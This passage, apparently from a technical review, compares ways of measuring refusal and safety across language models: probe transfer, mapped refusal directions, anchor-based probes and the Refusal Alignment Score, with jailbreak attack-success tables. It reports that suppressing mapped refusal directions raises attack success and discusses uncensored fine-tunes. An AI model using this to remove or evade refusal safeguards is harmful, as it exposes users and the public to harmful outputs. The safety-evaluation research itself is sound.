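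Moving a probe from model A to model B requires the opposite map, from B to A, because, as Sadeghi and Becker explain, the probe can score an activation from B only after it has been translated into A's space. If M is the matrix of this map and w is the probe's weights in A, its weights in B are Mᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text and tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. Mapped mean differences kept a smaller share of their effect on behaviour in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance.

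The largest test of mapped refusal directions is recent. In November 2026, Armstrong and colleagues reported results for 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They added each mapped direction to the target model's activations on harmless prompts and compared the rise in refusals with the rise that the target's own direction caused:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Share of the target's own effect |
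|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions | 102% |
| 600 school maths problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions, with a random source direction | 0% |

Using source and target models from the same family made little difference. The choice of training prompts mattered much more, because the training activations determine the map only along directions in which they vary. Maths problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so when the map is trained on them, the penalty on W shrinks it towards zero along the refusal direction.

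The 102% is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because a flexible map can construct the target's own refusal direction, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) warns. If the training prompts include harmful and harmless instructions, a map that predicts the target's activations well has to turn the source's mean difference into the target's, even if the two models process refusal differently. The target could also have supplied this direction itself, since Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built in the target from the same 32 prompts had 97% of the full effect. The 54% from ordinary questions is more informative because those prompts were not chosen to contrast harmful with harmless requests. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* used a stricter map that could only rotate activations, and still found that suppressing the mapped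 direction raised attack success in every non-transformer model it tested. Suppressing a random direction had much less effect.

Mapping one model's activations into another's coordinates doesn't provide a common unit of strength, even if the map is accurate. Suppose harmful prompts average 16 and harmless prompts average 4 in model A, and model B's activations are mapped into A's coordinates and scored there. Because the map is trained to reproduce A's activations, B's scores will also average about 16 and 4. This holds whether B's own gap is large or small, as long as B separates the two classes well enough for the map to distinguish them.

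Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred anchor prompts, which are the same for every model, and train a probe on these angles. This assumes that the anchors are arranged similarly in every model. They tested whether such a probe could detect unsafe replies in a model it was not trained on, for prompts from two datasets. For targets in their main group of six models, they chose the source probe by its performance on the other models in the group. The last three rows show models from other families:

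| Target | AUC, BeaverTails | AUC, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Main group, probe trained on the target itself | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Main group, transferred probe | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B, transferred probe | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B, transferred probe | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probe | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails results for the last three models are noisy because at most 4.8% of their replies were unsafe. A target model can have the signal even if a transferred probe has a low AUC. In another task, predicting whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct, transferred probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785.

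### Does a higher curve mean stronger refusal?

Researchers who want to compare magnitudes often divide by activation length. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) divides the length of the mean difference by the average activation length "to enable comparison between models with different activation scales", and plots the result by layer. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on example replies, on replies with written reasoning about safety, or on preferences between replies.

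The table combines the layer profiles with the models' attack success rates. WildJailbreak contains adversarial prompts, and the StrongREJECT set contains harmful requests in seven forms, including direct requests and role play.

| Model and training | Where the ratio is highest | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (32 layers), examples | Layers 22–27, then declines | 47.8% | 34.3% |
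| Llama, reasoning | Rises gradually, no sharp peak | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama, preferences | Layers 22–27, then declines | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma (42 layers), examples | Layers 27–31 | 44.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Layers 24–26 and 36–37 | 38.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma, preferences | Climbs steeply in the late layers | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen (36 layers), examples | Layers 22–30, then declines | 35.3% | 7.4% |
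| Qwen, reasoning | Rises gradually to layers 31–35 | 36.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen, preferences | Layers 22–30, then declines | 18.8% | 3.8% |

Gemma trained on preferences fits the idea that a higher curve means stronger refusal. Its ratio climbs unusually far in the late layers, and its attack success rates are the lowest in the table. The other models fit less well. In Llama, training on examples and training on preferences both produced a peak at layers 22 to 27, but the StrongREJECT rate was 34.3% after training on examples and 1.2% after training on preferences. Training on reasoning produced no sharp peak, yet its rate of 6.7% was much lower than the rate for training on examples.

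The ranking of the model families also depends on the test. Among the preference-trained models, Llama had a lower attack success rate than Qwen on StrongREJECT but a higher one on WildJailbreak, so ranking them by the height of a single curve can't match both results.

The same share of activation length also has different effects in different model families. Armstrong and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction at five strengths, measured in units of the model's typical activation length, and looked for the weakest that made the model refuse half of the harmless prompts. This was 0.1 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.4 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The tested strengths were far apart, so the exact ratios between these values are uncertain, but a share of 0.3 could evidently be a large push towards refusal in one model and a small one in another.

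Among the reasoning-trained models, Gemma and Qwen consistently wrote out their reasoning before answering, while Llama did so only for some prompts. A measurement taken at the end of the prompt may therefore be too early for some of these models.

The study's comparisons within each family are more convincing than the heights of the curves. In all three families, the directions from training on examples and on preferences were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning. Each comparison uses one set of coordinates, so the researchers can check whether the pattern recurs across families without a common unit.

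### The Refusal Alignment Score, stage by stage

The remaining option is to calibrate internal scores to behaviour. Huang and colleagues do this with the Refusal Alignment Score (RAS), which runs from 0 to 100. They applied it to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, using each family's official chat model as its reference. The method assumes that all versions within a family still have compatible coordinates. It has five stages.

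The first step is to compute a mean-difference direction at every layer of the reference model from 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts, at the last token before the reply.

**2. Choosing the layers.** Suitable layers are neighbouring ones where the gap between the average cosine scores of harmful and harmless prompts is large and stable. Huang and colleagues chose layers by hand, after also checking how well they separated the calibration models. They used layers 22–30 for Llama, 27–29 for Gemma and 22–26 for Qwen.

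**3. Scoring the calibration models.** The calibration models are other versions from the same family, some deliberately altered to refuse less. Each model gets two scores. U is its average cosine with the frozen directions over the chosen layers for the 11 harmful prompts, and J is the same average for jailbreak versions of those prompts.

**4. Calibrate.** Combine the two averages into a raw score s, and measure how far it has dropped from the reference:

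s = 0.5 × U + 0.5 × J

d = s(reference) − s(model)

The next step is to divide the drop, d, by b, the median drop among calibration models that have a positive drop and an attack success rate of at least 80%. A value of d/b = 1 means the drop is typical of a model that answers most harmful requests. If no model qualifies, b is the 90th percentile of all the positive drops.

The same drop can have different consequences in different families, so a second correction follows. For each calibration model with a positive drop and a higher attack success rate than the reference, divide the rise in that rate by d/b. The median of these ratios is the family's slope, and the median of the three families' slopes is the global slope. Then

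γ = 1 + 0.5 × (family slope / global slope − 1)

aligned drop = γ × d/b

RAS = 100 / (1 + e^(5 × (aligned drop − 0.75)))

**5. Score new models.** Keep everything from the first four stages fixed, run the harmful and jailbreak prompts through the new model, and apply the same formulas. The model doesn't need to generate replies for this stage.

A model with no drop from its reference scores 100 / (1 + e^(−3.75)) = 97.7. An aligned drop of 1 gives 100 / (1 + e^1.25) = 22.3.

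The calibration values differ considerably between families:

| Family | Reference's raw score | Reference's ASR | b | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 10.6% | 0.378 | 0.971 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.009 | 23.0% | 0.141 | 1.269 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.242 | 23.6% | 0.331 | 1.000 |

The Gemma and Qwen references have nearly the same attack success rate, but their raw cosines are 0.009 and 0.242, so raw cosines can't be used to rank these families. The same drop in raw cosine also gives a different RAS after calibration. A drop of 0.1 gives an RAS of 92 in Llama and 32 in Gemma.

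The families share a global slope, so adding or recalibrating one family can change the scores of the others. When Huang and colleagues calibrated Llama on progressively weakened copies of its reference model instead of on separate models, the scores of those copies changed by 3.2 points on average.

### How well it predicts behaviour

Huang and colleagues scored 18 models that had played no part in the calibration, six from each family. They compared RAS with 100 minus the attack success rate in percent, measured on a separate set of harmful requests. Agreement is the share of model pairs that both measures put in the same order, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

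| Models | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.934 [0.83, 0.98] | 0.851 [0.64, 0.94] | 83.0% (127 of 153) |
| Llama, 6 | 0.926 [0.46, 0.99] | 0.943 [0.52, 1.00] | 93.3% (14 of 15) |
| Gemma, 6 | 0.994 [0.94, 1.00] | 0.771 [0.00, 1.00] | 80.0% (12 of 15) |
| Qwen, 6 | 0.952 [0.62, 0.99] | 0.943 [0.52, 1.00] | 93.3% (14 of 15) |

With six models per family, the intervals are wide. The Gemma data are compatible with anything from no rank correlation to a perfect one, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.994. The choice of models helps explain the difference. Three of the six Gemma models have names indicating that someone deliberately removed their refusals. A score that only separated those three from the other three would produce a high Pearson correlation. If it ordered the pairs within each group at random, it would order 12 of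 the 15 pairs correctly on average, which is the number observed.

Judging again by their names, eight of the 18 models had weakened refusals. If those eight also had the highest attack success rates, a score that only separated them from the others would agree with behaviour on about 76% of pairs. The actual agreement was modestly higher, at 83.0%. Agreement was lower for pairs from different families (80.6%) than for pairs within a family (88.9%).

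The main advantage of RAS is speed. Scoring five Gemma models took 392 seconds, including setup, compared with 31,548 seconds for generating and judging replies. The 392 seconds exclude the behavioural tests used for calibration, which covered 20 models, two more than RAS then scored. RAS is therefore most useful to someone who expects to check many more versions of the same three models.

### Models that the score gets wrong

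Models with similar average cosines can have very different attack success rates. Lexi-Uncensored-V2, one of the Llama calibration models, has an average cosine of 0.064 on direct harmful requests and an attack success rate of 93.9%. Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano has almost the same cosine, 0.074, but an attack success rate of 28.1%. Calibration doesn't remove this mismatch. The formulas give Lexi an RAS of about 68, while another uncensored Llama model with a lower attack success rate, 63.3%, has an RAS of only 35. Lexi seems to have kept part of the original internal pattern but lost the behaviour that usually accompanies it.

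The opposite error occurs in Gemma, where a version trained on reasoning examples appears less safe than the reference even though its attack success rate is lower (7.6% compared with 23.0%). Its cosine on direct harmful requests is −0.026, below the reference's 0.037, and its RAS is about 86 when calculated from the formulas. Further training can move refusal away from the reference's directions without weakening refusal, as replay did in Mistral and Llama, and any such move lowers RAS.

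### Why every reference scores 97.7

RAS can't show which family's official model is safer. Each reference's drop is its raw score minus itself, which is zero, so all three references score 97.7 regardless of their attack success rates. If Gemma's reference were replaced with a model that answered every harmful request, the new reference would still score 97.7, provided the calibration remained possible.

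The formula also leaves little room for scores above the reference's. MAGIC, a Qwen version, has a higher raw score than its reference and a lower attack success rate (13.9% against 23.6%), but its RAS is only 1.4 points higher, at 99.1. The Llama reference has a RAS of 97.7 and an attack success rate of 10.6%. Comparing RAS across the two families would therefore make MAGIC look safer than the Llama reference, even though MAGIC's attack success rate is higher. Calibration already requires measuring the attack success rate of every reference, so a paper that reports RAS for several families can print these rates next to the scores.
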